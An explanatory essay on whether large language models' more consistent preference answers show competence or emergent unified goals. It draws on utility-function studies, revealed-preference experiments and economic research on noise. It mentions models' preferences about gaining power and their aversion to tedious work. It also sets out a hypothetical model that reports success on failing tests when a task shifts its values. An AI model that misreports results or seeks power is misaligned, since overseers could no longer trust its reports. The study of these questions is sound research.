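# Consistent answers in AI models: telling competence from unified goals

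## What are the rival explanations of consistent answers?

When researchers ask large language models about their preferences, small models often contradict themselves, and larger ones do so less. Researchers disagree about why. Some think AI systems are acquiring values of their own, which would affect how far anyone should trust them to act unsupervised. Others think the larger models may just be better at understanding the questions.

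*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on a list of outcomes that included receiving a kayak, receiving a horse and receiving $10. Suppose, with invented answers, that a small model picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the $10, and the $10 over the kayak. These circular choices are called a preference cycle. Suppose also that a much larger model picks the horse over both the kayak and the $10, and the kayak over the $10, which gives a consistent ranking. Why are the larger model's answers more consistent?

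Consistent answers to a few questions may be due to luck. Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions with two possible answers each. Only two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles, so a model that answered at random would still look consistent three times out of four. If the consistency holds up over hundreds of outcomes and many thousands of questions, it needs an explanation other than luck.

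### From answers to a utility function

Researchers usually test a model's preferences with a forced choice. The model reads two options, labelled A and B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It may reply only with a letter, so it can't answer "equal" or "it depends". Because models generate text with some randomness, the same question can get different answers. Researchers therefore ask it repeatedly, swap the order of the options in case the model favours whichever comes first, and count how often each option is chosen.

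"The model prefers the horse" is shorthand for "the model picks the horse in most of these trials" and doesn't yet imply anything about wanting. Answers to direct questions like these are stated preferences. A model's choices during a concrete task show its revealed preferences, which can differ from its stated ones.

Decision theorists, who study rational choice, usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity means that if the horse is at least as good as the kayak, and the kayak is at least as good as the $10, then the horse is at least as good as the $10. The small model's answers violate transitivity.

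The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a theorem that preferences over a finite set of options fit a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties.

We can build one by giving each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. For the large model, the horse scores 3, the kayak scores 2 and the $10 scores 1. Transitivity guarantees that this works in general, because the horse matches or beats everything that the kayak matches or beats, so it can't have a lower score. No such scores exist for the small model. The kayak's score would have to be higher than the horse's, the horse's higher than the $10's, and the $10's higher than the kayak's, so the kayak's score would have to be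 higher than itself.

The scores 3, 2 and 1 record only the order of the options, so 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well. To say how much better the horse is, researchers need more information, such as how often it is chosen over the other options. A utility model is a statistical model that uses those frequencies to score the options, then predicts choices from the differences between scores.

The fact that a model's answers fit a utility function is less impressive than it sounds. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that if preference means nothing more than choice, and the chooser has to choose, then preferences are automatically complete. This applies directly to forced choice. Transitivity is more demanding, but plenty of things satisfy it. For example, a program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet has complete and transitive preferences,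 but nobody would credit it with values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites a complaint among philosophers that representations of this kind "come cheap".

Consistency here means any agreement among a model's answers across repeats, rewordings or related questions. Preference coherence is narrower: it means the model's choices form an order without cycles, so that a utility function can describe them. Neither term implies a particular cause.

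### Four explanations

The most ordinary explanation is competence, meaning how well a model understands questions, knows facts and reasons, whatever it favours. A small model may mix up which option was A, or fail to connect a horse with stable fees or its resale price, so its choice may depend on incidental wording. Larger models make fewer of these errors, which would make their answers more consistent.

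The strongest form of this explanation requires no change in what the model favours. Both models could favour the horse by the same amount, but if the small one's answers contained more random error, standard formulas for noisy choice would predict more cycles in them. The ranking needn't reflect the model's own values either. Much of the order among horses, kayaks and ten-dollar bills follows from what things sell for and what most people like, so a model that knows those facts can reproduce the order from that knowledge alone.

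When several questions share a conversation, answers can also be consistent because a language model bases each one on all the preceding text, including its own earlier answers. If it has already chosen a horse over a kayak and a kayak over $10, a capable model can infer that choosing the horse over $10 would be consistent, whatever it favours. Speakers in human writing also often stick to what they have just said, so a model trained on that writing is unlikely to contradict itself outright. Even if the first couple of answers were random, the rest would still be consistent with them.

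According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Payne, Bettman and Johnson hold a related view, that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them and that the framing of the question influences the result. Keeping to earlier answers would also make larger models more consistent, since they are better at tracking a long transcript and drawing inferences from it. But this can't explain why the answers Mazeika and colleagues collected agreed, because they sampled each answer independently, without showing the model its earlier ones.

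The consistency could also belong to a character the model plays. Models learn from text about an immense range of people, and to predict that text well, they must be able to write as many of them. Assistant training then makes one persona the default, usually a helpful and even-tempered one. Ajayi and colleagues associate this view with Murray Shanahan and colleagues and with the pseudonymous writer janus. In one version, a model is a superposition of a vast number of possible characters and has no single stable identity.

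On this account, a large model keeps ranking the horse first for much the same reason that a good novelist keeps a character's tastes the same throughout a book, where a weaker writer would let them drift. Clearing the conversation wouldn't change the ranking, because the model plays the same default character in each new one. Asking the model to write as somebody else should change the ranking a great deal, and a skilled enough model would then give the new character an equally consistent ranking of its own.

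The remaining explanation is that the model has a unified goal, meaning one set of priorities that governs its choices across different kinds of situation. Its answers would then agree because they all come from those priorities. Mazeika and colleagues defend a similar view. They argue that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, that these systems go beyond parroting biases in the training data, and that models increasingly use them to guide decisions.

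Decision theory has an old argument for expecting goals and coherence to go together. Suppose a stamp collector owns stamp A, but she prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and she'll pay a dealer 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she has A again and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. A system that pursues a goal well has a reason to get rid of such cycles. Training a system to succeed at many tasks could conceivably also push it towards a single scale of value that it reuses everywhere.

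I don't want to make too much of the stamps.

The argument works only if the collector keeps paying at every turn, no matter how much she has already lost, and a model answering survey questions loses no money when its preferences form a cycle. The argument also gives goal-directed systems a reason to be coherent, but it doesn't show whether coherent answers come from goal-directed systems.

The four explanations are compatible. A model has to understand the questions before a unified goal can show in its answers, so the unified-goal explanation also depends on competence. A persona could have one firm set of priorities, and if the model never left that persona, the persona and the goal would be hard to tell apart in practice. In a single long conversation, all four could affect the same answer. A researcher can remove one source of agreement and measure how much agreement remains.

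### One goal or several values

A model could also have real values but no single goal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave an influential account of this kind, about people, in September 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, describes human values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

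Shards form through reward. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's brain registers a reward. Credit assignment, the process of working out which recent steps earned the reward, then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are around but has little effect when the person is filling in a tax return.

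The same reasoning extends to artificial agents that learn from reward. For example, an agent might train on mazes where it always starts on the left and the exit is always somewhere in the right half. It might learn a single goal, to reach the exit, and search for it wherever it is. Shard theorists expect more of a mixture of tendencies, including one to head right, with each taking over in situations like those in which it was learned. The two agents could behave identically in the training mazes but might behave differently if the exit were moved to the left.

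A formula makes the difference more exact. Let v₁, v₂ and so on score an outcome x on each thing the model favours, such as money or other people's welfare, and let w₁(c), w₂(c) and so on be the weights those things carry in context c. The overall score is

U(x, c) = w₁(c)·v₁(x) + w₂(c)·v₂(x) + …

The weights in the formula stay the same in every context if a model has a unified goal, but change if its values depend on context. A model can therefore favour many things and still have a unified goal, as long as it trades them off at the same rate in every context. Surveys can fail to distinguish the two cases. If a thousand questions in the same format amount to one context, the weights stay fixed throughout, and even a model with context-dependent values will produce a perfectly consistent ordering.

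Sometimes the options being compared change how much each value counts, and preferences then form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of three cars. Speed stands out when comparing the first with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third. A buyer could have cyclic preferences here without misunderstanding anything about the cars.

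The philosopher John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes how the buyer sees a car, then the description of the option should include that change, and the buyer's preferences are still transitive. He may be right, but describing options this way also allows a utility function to have separate entries for "horse, in a survey" and "horse, in a negotiation". Such a function can fit almost any behaviour, and its survey entry no longer helps to predict choices in the negotiation.

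The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do. Suppose a model weighs candour at 0.8 and finishing the job at 0.2 when it answers a questionnaire. Asked whether it would rather admit that a program failed its tests or report success, it picks the admission. If the goal is unified, it will make the same choice during a real programming task. If the task shifts the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, it will report success, and its questionnaire answers would not have predicted this, however consistent they were. Ajayi and colleagues similarly argue that trust depends on one choice being some guide to the next when the reasons change.

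If a model's values depend on context, someone who has watched it in one kind of situation can still predict what it will do in similar ones. But a model must have a unified goal for its choices in one setting to predict its choices in a very different one that nobody has examined.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing the test in four ways. They can ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. They can assign the model a different persona. They can add a comprehension control, a separate test of whether the model understands the options, and compare small and large models only on material that both understand. And they can move from survey questions to a very different setting, such as a task with consequences.

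In the persona test, a ranking that changes with the persona fits the character explanation well, but it doesn't rule out an underlying goal, since an actor with firm views can still speak somebody else's lines. The table treats each explanation as if it were the only one that applied, and lists context-dependent values in a separate row.

| Explanation | Context cleared | Persona changed | Understanding held fixed | Setting changed |
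|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better understanding, less noise | Consistency stays | Consistency stays; ranking may move | Large model's advantage mostly disappears | Orderly answers in each setting; no reason for rankings to match |
| Keeping to earlier answers | Consistency falls | Little change while earlier answers remain visible | Advantage remains only where earlier answers are visible | Rankings match only if earlier answers carry over |
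| Imitating a coherent character | Consistency stays, as the default persona returns | Ranking changes with the character | Advantage can remain | Ranking holds while the character does |
| Unified goal | Same ranking | Same ranking, at least beneath the role-play | Advantage can remain | Same priorities govern choices |
| Context-dependent values | Consistency stays within one kind of situation | Ranking may change, if the persona shifts the weights | Advantage can remain | Ranking shifts with the weights |

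## What evidence links consistency to capability?

Much of the debate about capability and consistency starts from one experiment, in which Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events and measured how 23 chat models ranked them. Eighteen of the models had openly available weights, and the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were proprietary. The events included a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, Japanese citizenship for some AIs, and presents such as the kayak.

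Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Each pair needs 20 answers, ten in each order, so covering them all would take about 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers instead started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a provisional utility model to the answers. They then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons, since answers about those pairs would be the most informative. By default, this method covers about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total.

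The utility model was of a type called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome x an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows the outcome's value to wobble from one trial to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a number into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. Suppose the horse averages 1.0 and the kayak 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The gap between them is 0.6 and the square root also comes to 0.6, so the horse's chance is Φ(1), or 84%.

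The researchers tested the scores on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In 92.0% of these pairs, GPT-4o chose the higher-scoring outcome more often than the other. A simulated respondent that picked A or B at random did so in 50.3%. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing its favoured option in a pair about 90% of the time on average. The random respondent did so 59% of the time, because twenty random answers seldom split exactly ten and ten.

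Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decisiveness alone would be weak evidence of consistency, since a model could be firm about every pair and still have cyclic preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

### Lotteries and means to an end

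Gambles offer a way to check the distances between the scores. A 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing can enter the comparisons as an outcome in its own right, and so get its own score. Someone who maximises expected utility will value this lottery L at the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = p₁·U(x₁) + p₂·U(x₂) + …

If $100 scores 1.0 and nothing scores −0.6, the lottery should score 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues measured how far the actual scores fell from these averages. The error shrank as models did better on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, with a correlation of −0.87. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling line.)

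Another test used implicit lotteries, which don't mention any probabilities. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" could come true if any of several candidates wins, so its score should be close to the average of the scores for those candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The error was again smaller in models with higher MMLU accuracy, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68.

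A further test looked for instrumental value, which means valuing something for what it leads to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other a 20% chance. This makes the scenario a two-step Markov process, in which the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state. If a model cares about the starting states only as routes to the endings, the value of each should be

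V(start) = p·r(good) + (1 − p)·r(bad)

where p is the chance of the good ending and r is the reward attached to an ending. With rewards of 1 and 0, the two starting states would be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers looked for the rewards that brought these values closest to the language model's own scores, and the mismatch that remained was smaller in larger models.

Each scenario had only four scores to match, so some of the good fits could have been accidents. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work lower the chance of a promotion. The mismatch was then much larger, and the effect disappeared. This is a good control because it shows that the fit depends on how the world works and that the method doesn't produce it automatically. But a model could pass this test just by knowing that hard work tends to lead to promotion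 and that people speak well of both.

### Structure as an argument against parroting

Mazeika and colleagues argue from this structure that the models are not just parroting. A model that had picked up thousands of unrelated biases might well prefer the horse to the kayak, but there would be no reason for its choices to fit a single scale. There would be even less reason for a gamble to score the average of its prizes, or for a promising start to score the value of the outcome it leads to. The paper also reports that simple classifiers called linear probes can recover the scores from a large model's internal activity, and that larger models more often name their highest-scoring outcome when they answer in their own words.

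The argument works well against the simplest kind of parroting, where a model repeats separate scraps of remembered text, but less well against a model that has learned how opinions fit together. The people who wrote the training data also mostly preferred more money to less and a likely prize to an unlikely one, so a good enough summary of their opinions would have much of the same structure. The researchers themselves suspect that larger models have similar preferences because they share training data. They still argue that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and make it possible to maximise something. Utilities do have these mathematical properties, but the models could have learned that structure from the text.

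### What the horizontal axis measures

The graphs behind these trends plot coherence against accuracy on MMLU. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers worked, describes MMLU as an exam in subject-matter expertise and groups it with tests of recall and structured reasoning. So the graphs show that models that know more give more coherent answers. Both the competence explanation and the idea that values emerge with scale predict this result.

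MMLU is also multiple choice, like the preference questions. A model that loses track of which option was B will lose marks on the exam and also contradict itself about its preferences. This was a serious problem in early models. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, a study of multiple-choice tests, reported performance swings of up to 75% when only the order of the answers changed.

Several of the coherence tests also test reasoning. A model has to combine a probability with a prize to rank a 50% chance of $100 correctly, and a weak model might respond only to the "$100" and rank the gamble far too high. The implicit lotteries require some idea of who might win an election, and the Markov scenarios require knowledge of cause and effect.

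None of this makes the trends wrong, but a correlation across 23 models can't show which of several changes explains them. Knowledge, reasoning and practice at following instructions tend to improve together as developers build larger models, and values, if models have them, could be developing over the same period.

### Choices that come with work

All of those questions were hypothetical, since the models would never receive what they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models from ten providers choices that had a consequence. Each model named the option it preferred on the first line of its reply and then had to do it. The researchers therefore call the results revealed preferences. The consequence is modest (more of one kind of work and less of another), but it is greater than in a survey.

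In one experiment, models chose which questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 "leisure" questions, written by working backwards from what models produce when free to write about anything. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories. In another experiment, the options were 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economically valuable work, and each model made 720 choices. To save money, the researchers cut off replies to the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments), but they didn't warn the models of this before they chose.

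Many of these models score so high on MMLU that it no longer separates them, so Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores ran from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For coherence, they took every triple of questions that a model had compared with one another and counted the share that formed cycles. They also measured preference strength, which is the average distance between the fitted probability of choosing an option and 50%:

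S = average of |p − 0.5|

A model with no preferences at all would score 0, and one that was certain about every pair would score 0.5.

More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. An appendix repeats the analysis with six other measures of capability, including two versions of a chatbot leaderboard and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Correlation with the Intelligence Index | Range across the six other yardsticks |
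|---|---|---|
| Cycles among Quora questions | −0.67 | −0.64 to −0.82 |
| Preference strength, Quora questions | 0.51 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Preference strength, GDPval tasks | 0.55 | 0.53 to 0.64 |

This is a useful replication. It uses newer models, realistic tasks and several measures of capability, and it finds the same trend that Mazeika and colleagues found with kayaks and asteroids. It doesn't remove the confound, though, because nearly all of those measures are measures of ability. The science questions have the largest correlation with cycling, −0.82, but only 15 of the models had scores on them. The only measure that isn't a test or a leaderboard is the model's release date. Its correlation with cycling is −0.69, about the same as the Intelligence Index's, and any steady change in how companies build models could produce a similar correlation.

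The tedium experiment comes closer to showing a change in what models favour. Wang and colleagues offered each model a choice between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

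Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone instilled this aversion on purpose, since developers train models to do tedious work and customers pay for it. This is a reasonable argument that the models aren't just echoing their training objectives. The widening gap is weaker evidence that the aversion itself grows, because the smaller models could be equally averse but make random errors that hide it.

### Does the position of an option outweigh its content?

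Soon after *Utility Engineering* came out, critics tried some of its questions and found that the order of the options often affected the answer more than their content did. A model would pick A, then pick A again after the two options were swapped. Averaging over both orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 split, so the order favors neither outcome. Still, the critics saw the effect as a sign that the underlying preferences were weak and that the experiment might not be measuring what it seemed to.

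Mazeika and colleagues answered in an appendix, arguing that always picking A is how some models express indifference when the format forces them to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. When the researchers raised the money to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car. So GPT-4o was responding to the content, and position determined its choice only when the options were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the pairs where it had no firm preference, picked B in both orders.

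The pattern is easy to write down. Suppose a model picks the first option whenever

U(first) − U(second) + b > 0

where b is a fixed bonus for coming first. Swapping the options reverses the gap in utility but leaves b alone. If the gap is bigger than b, the same outcome wins in both orders, and if it is smaller, the first position wins both times. For GPT-4o, the car is within b of $3,000 but not of $1,000 or $10,000.

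Research on models as judges of other models' writing is consistent with this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is most pronounced when the candidate answers are close in quality. The appendix also shows that utility models fit much better after averaging over both orders, and presents this as strong evidence for the indifference reading. That seems too strong. Averaging turns "always A" into 50–50 whatever the cause, so it would also clean up the data from a model that hadn't compared the options properly. Order effects on exams with right answers can't reflect indifference between outcomes either, though a model that doesn't know the answer may fall back on a favourite letter in much the same way.

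How plausible indifference is depends on the size of b, which Wang and colleagues estimated for each of their models. They used Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On the Quora questions, the bias was 62 points for GPT 5.4, small enough to work as a tie-breaker, but 483 for Llama 3.3 70B. The best-liked and least-liked categories of question are typically a little over 600 points apart, so Llama's indifference would have to cover most of that range. On the GDPval tasks, Llama's bias was 964 points, or odds of 257 to one in favour of whichever task came first, which is hard to explain as indifference.

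Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average than the other models, at 94 points compared with 230 on the Quora questions and 101 compared with 417 on the GDPval tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets models consider both options more fully. If so, the other models are biased partly because they fail to compare the options, which is a matter of competence.

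Position bias directly affects the capability trend, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw answers, with the options in random order. A model that always takes the first option will choose the kayak over the horse, the horse over the $10, and the $10 over the kayak if the chosen option is listed first each time. It will produce about as many cycles as coin flips would. Position can't be the source of every cycle, since Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, still found significant cycling in seven open-weight models after fixing the order and wording. But it could account for a good part of the difference in cycling between weak and strong models.

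When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycling on the Quora questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, with 14 models remaining. On the GDPval tasks it was only −0.25 among the remaining 13, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Five of the seven models excluded from the GDPval analysis score 24 or lower on the Intelligence Index. The researchers accept that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval trend, but they prefer the unfiltered results because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for describing how the models behave, but it is a problem if the results are used as evidence that values emerge with scale, because some of the improvement may only be that stronger models no longer pick whichever task comes first.

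## Could less noise alone make answers more consistent?

Position bias is only one of the errors that larger models may make less often. We can use the formula in Mazeika and colleagues' utility model to calculate how much more consistent answers would become if such errors became rarer and nothing else changed.

### Fewer cycles from the same preferences

Under the formula, the model in effect answers each question by drawing a value for each outcome from a bell curve centred on that outcome's average, μ, and picking the outcome with the higher value. The noise is the curve's standard deviation, σ, which measures how far a drawn value typically falls from the average. The difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of √(σx² + σy²), so the model picks x with probability Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ).

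Suppose a model values the horse at 2, the kayak at 1 and the $10 at 0 on average, and that σ is 1 for all three. It chooses the horse over the kayak with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%, and the kayak over the $10 equally often. It chooses the horse over the $10 with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92%.

If the researchers ask each question once, a cycle can arise in two ways. The model might pick the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10 and the $10 over the horse, which has a probability of 0.760 × 0.760 × 0.0786, or 4.5%. Or it might make the less likely choice in both close comparisons, picking the kayak over the horse and the $10 over the kayak, and the more likely choice in the easy one, picking the horse over the $10. This has a probability of 0.240 × 0.240 × 0.921, or 5.3%. The total probability of a cycle is 9.8%.

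If the noise is cut to a third and the values stay the same, the horse beats the kayak 98.3% of the time and almost never loses to the $10. The most likely way to get a cycle is for both close comparisons to go wrong, which has a probability of 0.017 × 0.017, or about 0.03%.

| Noise σ (values fixed at 2, 1 and 0) | Horse beats kayak | Horse beats $10 | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| So large that answers are coin flips | 50% | 50% | 25% |
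| 2 | 64% | 76% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 9.8% |
| 1/2 | 92% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| 1/3 | 98.3% | 99.999% | 0.03% |

The models in the second and bottom rows have exactly the same preferences, but from their answers alone, a researcher would find one nearly as erratic as a coin and the other almost perfectly orderly. The table doesn't predict the rates for actual models, because real outcomes aren't evenly spaced and many of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 lie close together. It does show that a modest fall in noise is enough to reduce cycles dramatically.

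Measured consistency also depends on how researchers count the answers. If they ask each question 20 times and take the majority answer, the kayak will beat the horse only about 0.3% of the time even when σ is 1, because the errors mostly cancel out. Wang and colleagues used single answers, so their cycle rates are not comparable with rates from pooled answers.

### Stronger preferences or less noise?

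A model could also become more consistent because it cares more. Multiply every average value by three, and the chance of each choice changes exactly as if the noise had fallen to a third:

3(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) = (μx − μy) / √( (σx/3)² + (σy/3)² )

Choices depend only on the ratio of the value gap to the noise, so stronger preferences and less noise fit the same data equally well. Economists call this an identification problem. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of the ratio more precise, but it can't show whether the value gap or the noise has changed.

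Researchers who fit a utility model have to settle the matter by convention. If they hold the spread of the values fixed, a more consistent AI model will appear to have less noise, and if they hold the noise fixed, it will appear to have stronger preferences. Elo points hold the noise fixed, since a given lead means the same odds for every AI model. Wang and colleagues' measure of preference strength has the same ambiguity. When it rises with capability, the AI models may have stronger preferences, or they may just be making fewer mistakes.

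With a language model, a researcher can change the ratio directly. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness enters when the model picks its next word. If g is the gap between the model's internal scores for the letters A and B, the chance of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. A model that picks the horse 76% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 97% of the time at a temperature of one third, and 64% of the time at 2. Nothing inside the model has changed. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments, so this setting doesn't explain their trend. When they varied it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average scores at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. That is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but a correlation stays the same when every gap stretches by the same factor, so it gives no information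 about strength.

The data show which outcome has the higher average and, if the noise is similar for all outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps between averages. We can therefore test whether only the noise has changed. If so, the large model should rank everything in the same order as the small one, with the same relative distances. If the small model slightly prefers the horse to the kayak and the large one firmly prefers the kayak, less noise can't fully explain the change.

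Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted scores of different models and found that the larger the models, the more closely their scores agreed. Random error could produce part of this pattern, since two noisy measurements of the same ranking will agree less well than two precise ones. But each outcome appears in roughly 36 comparisons, which yield 720 answers. If those answers are independent, chance would shift the share of contests an outcome wins by only about two percentage points. Unless a small model's leanings are so weak that even this error hides them, its scores should be fairly reliable, so disagreement between small models suggests that their underlying rankings differ.

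The trends for power also suggest that larger models aren't just less noisy. The researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then correlated these ratings with the models' scores. Random error weakens correlations, so if larger models were only less noisy, every such correlation should move further from zero as models grow. Larger models did show a stronger aversion to coercive power. But for non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately high and didn't change with scale. Less noise would have raised it, unless the preference itself weakened at the same time.

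None of this requires larger models to have acquired their own values. A small model might misunderstand "You receive ownership of a popular domain name" in the same way every time. The error would then be part of the average value μ, and repeating the question would not remove it. Better understanding would correct the error and bring different models' answers closer together. The competence explanation therefore needs to cover stable misunderstandings as well as random slips.

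Removing noise from a model's answers can only reveal a ranking that is already there. So if less noise explains the whole trend, small models must have much the same ranking as large ones, and the ranking does not emerge with scale.

### How economists tackled the same problem

Economists have faced a similar problem when studying people. Studies of Germans, Chilean high-school graduates and trainee truckers found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more averse to risk. This could reflect a real difference in preferences or come from mistakes. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) aimed to separate these two explanations.

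The researchers invited a random sample of Danish adults to paid online experiments. In 2008, each participant made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, both decided by a coin flip. The safer gamble always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first choice to 220 in the last. A participant who makes no mistakes starts with the safer gamble and switches once the larger prize is big enough. The number of safe choices then measures risk aversion.

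Mistakes distort this measure. Suppose someone's preferences call for n safe choices out of ten, but with probability e she ignores them and picks at random. On average, she will make

n + (5 − n)·e

safe choices. Random picks pull the total towards five, the middle of the list. Someone who doesn't mind risk should make two safe choices on the 2008 list, so if she is error-prone she will make more than two and look cautious.

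In 2009, many of the same people completed a list with different prizes, on which a typical person should switch further down. A person with the mild risk aversion the researchers estimated for their sample should make three safe choices on the 2008 list and six on the 2009 list. If she picks at random 40% of the time, her averages become 3.8 and 5.6. She looks too cautious in 2008 and too bold in 2009, although her preferences didn't change.

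Andersson and colleagues found this reversal when they measured cognitive ability with 20 pattern-completion puzzles. On the 2008 list, people with higher scores made fewer safe choices, with a correlation of −0.073 among 1,756 participants. On the 2009 list, they made more, with a correlation of 0.114 among 1,142. Both correlations are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance. The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who gave usable answers to both lists. A real link between ability and risk aversion should have had the same sign on both lists.

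The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of picking the safer gamble is

P(safer) = Φ( ΔU / τ )

where ΔU is the difference in expected utility, scaled by the range of prizes on offer, and τ is the noise. This is essentially the formula for kayaks and horses. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, higher ability appeared to go with slightly lower risk aversion. When they let the noise depend on ability, that link was no longer distinguishable from zero, and each extra puzzle solved went with about 4% less noise. They concluded that ability is related to random decision-making and not to risk preferences.

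Some differences between people remained after allowing for noise. Participants who scored higher on agreeableness or openness were more averse to risk whether or not the model let noise vary. So the method can still detect real differences in preferences.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured consistency itself. The researchers gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, and points usually cost less in one than in the other. The computer then picked an account at random, and the participant could earn only the points in that account.

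Choices of this kind can contradict each other. Suppose that in one problem a full budget buys 100 points in account X or 50 in account Y, and a woman takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. She could have had 40 in X and 20 in Y for 80% of the budget, so she apparently prefers what she took. In another problem the full budget buys 50 points in X or 100 in Y, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y, although her first combination would have used only 80% of the budget. No utility function that values points can fit both choices.

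The researchers scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear. The woman in the example would score 0.8, because at 80% of her budget the rejected combinations would no longer have been cheaper. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the participants averaged 0.881.

Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. Consistency correlated at 0.193 with scores on a short test of cognitive reflection, which asks questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and at only 0.113 with attitudes to risk. A rise of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, attitudes to risk and other factors. They interpreted consistency as a sign of decision-making ability that also matters outside the experiment.

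Choi and colleagues warn, however, that consistency is necessary for good decisions but doesn't guarantee them. Someone who puts every point into account X will score a perfect 1, even though X is often more expensive than Y and pays out no more often. Choi and colleagues also note that people may cope with a complex problem by following a simple rule. Their choices will then be consistent, but the preferences that fit those choices may not be their true ones.

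### How far the human evidence carries over

The argument about noise is statistical, so it applies to models as well as people. If random error falls with ability, any measure that random error biases will appear to change with ability too. A researcher could also adapt the Danish design by offering a model a choice between ten tedious tasks and a varying number of creative ones, and seeing where it switches. Two lists of these choices with different ranges would bias an error-prone model's results in opposite directions, as they did for the Danes.

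But this design can separate noise only from preferences that affect which option people pick. Risk aversion moves the point at which someone switches options, while noise scatters choices around that point. The overall strength of someone's preferences doesn't move that point, and Andersson and colleagues fixed the scale of that strength by convention, as everyone has to. Their method could therefore show whether large models dislike tedious work, relative to creative work, more than small models do, but not whether large models care more about everything.

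The sizes of the correlations aren't directly comparable either. Among Dutch adults, the correlation between consistency and cognitive reflection was 0.193, while the studies of models found correlations of 0.67 or more. A narrow range of ability tends to weaken a correlation, and Dutch adults differ from one another far less than a model with half a billion parameters differs from GPT-4o. The models also differ in their training, whereas the Danish study compared each person with themselves.

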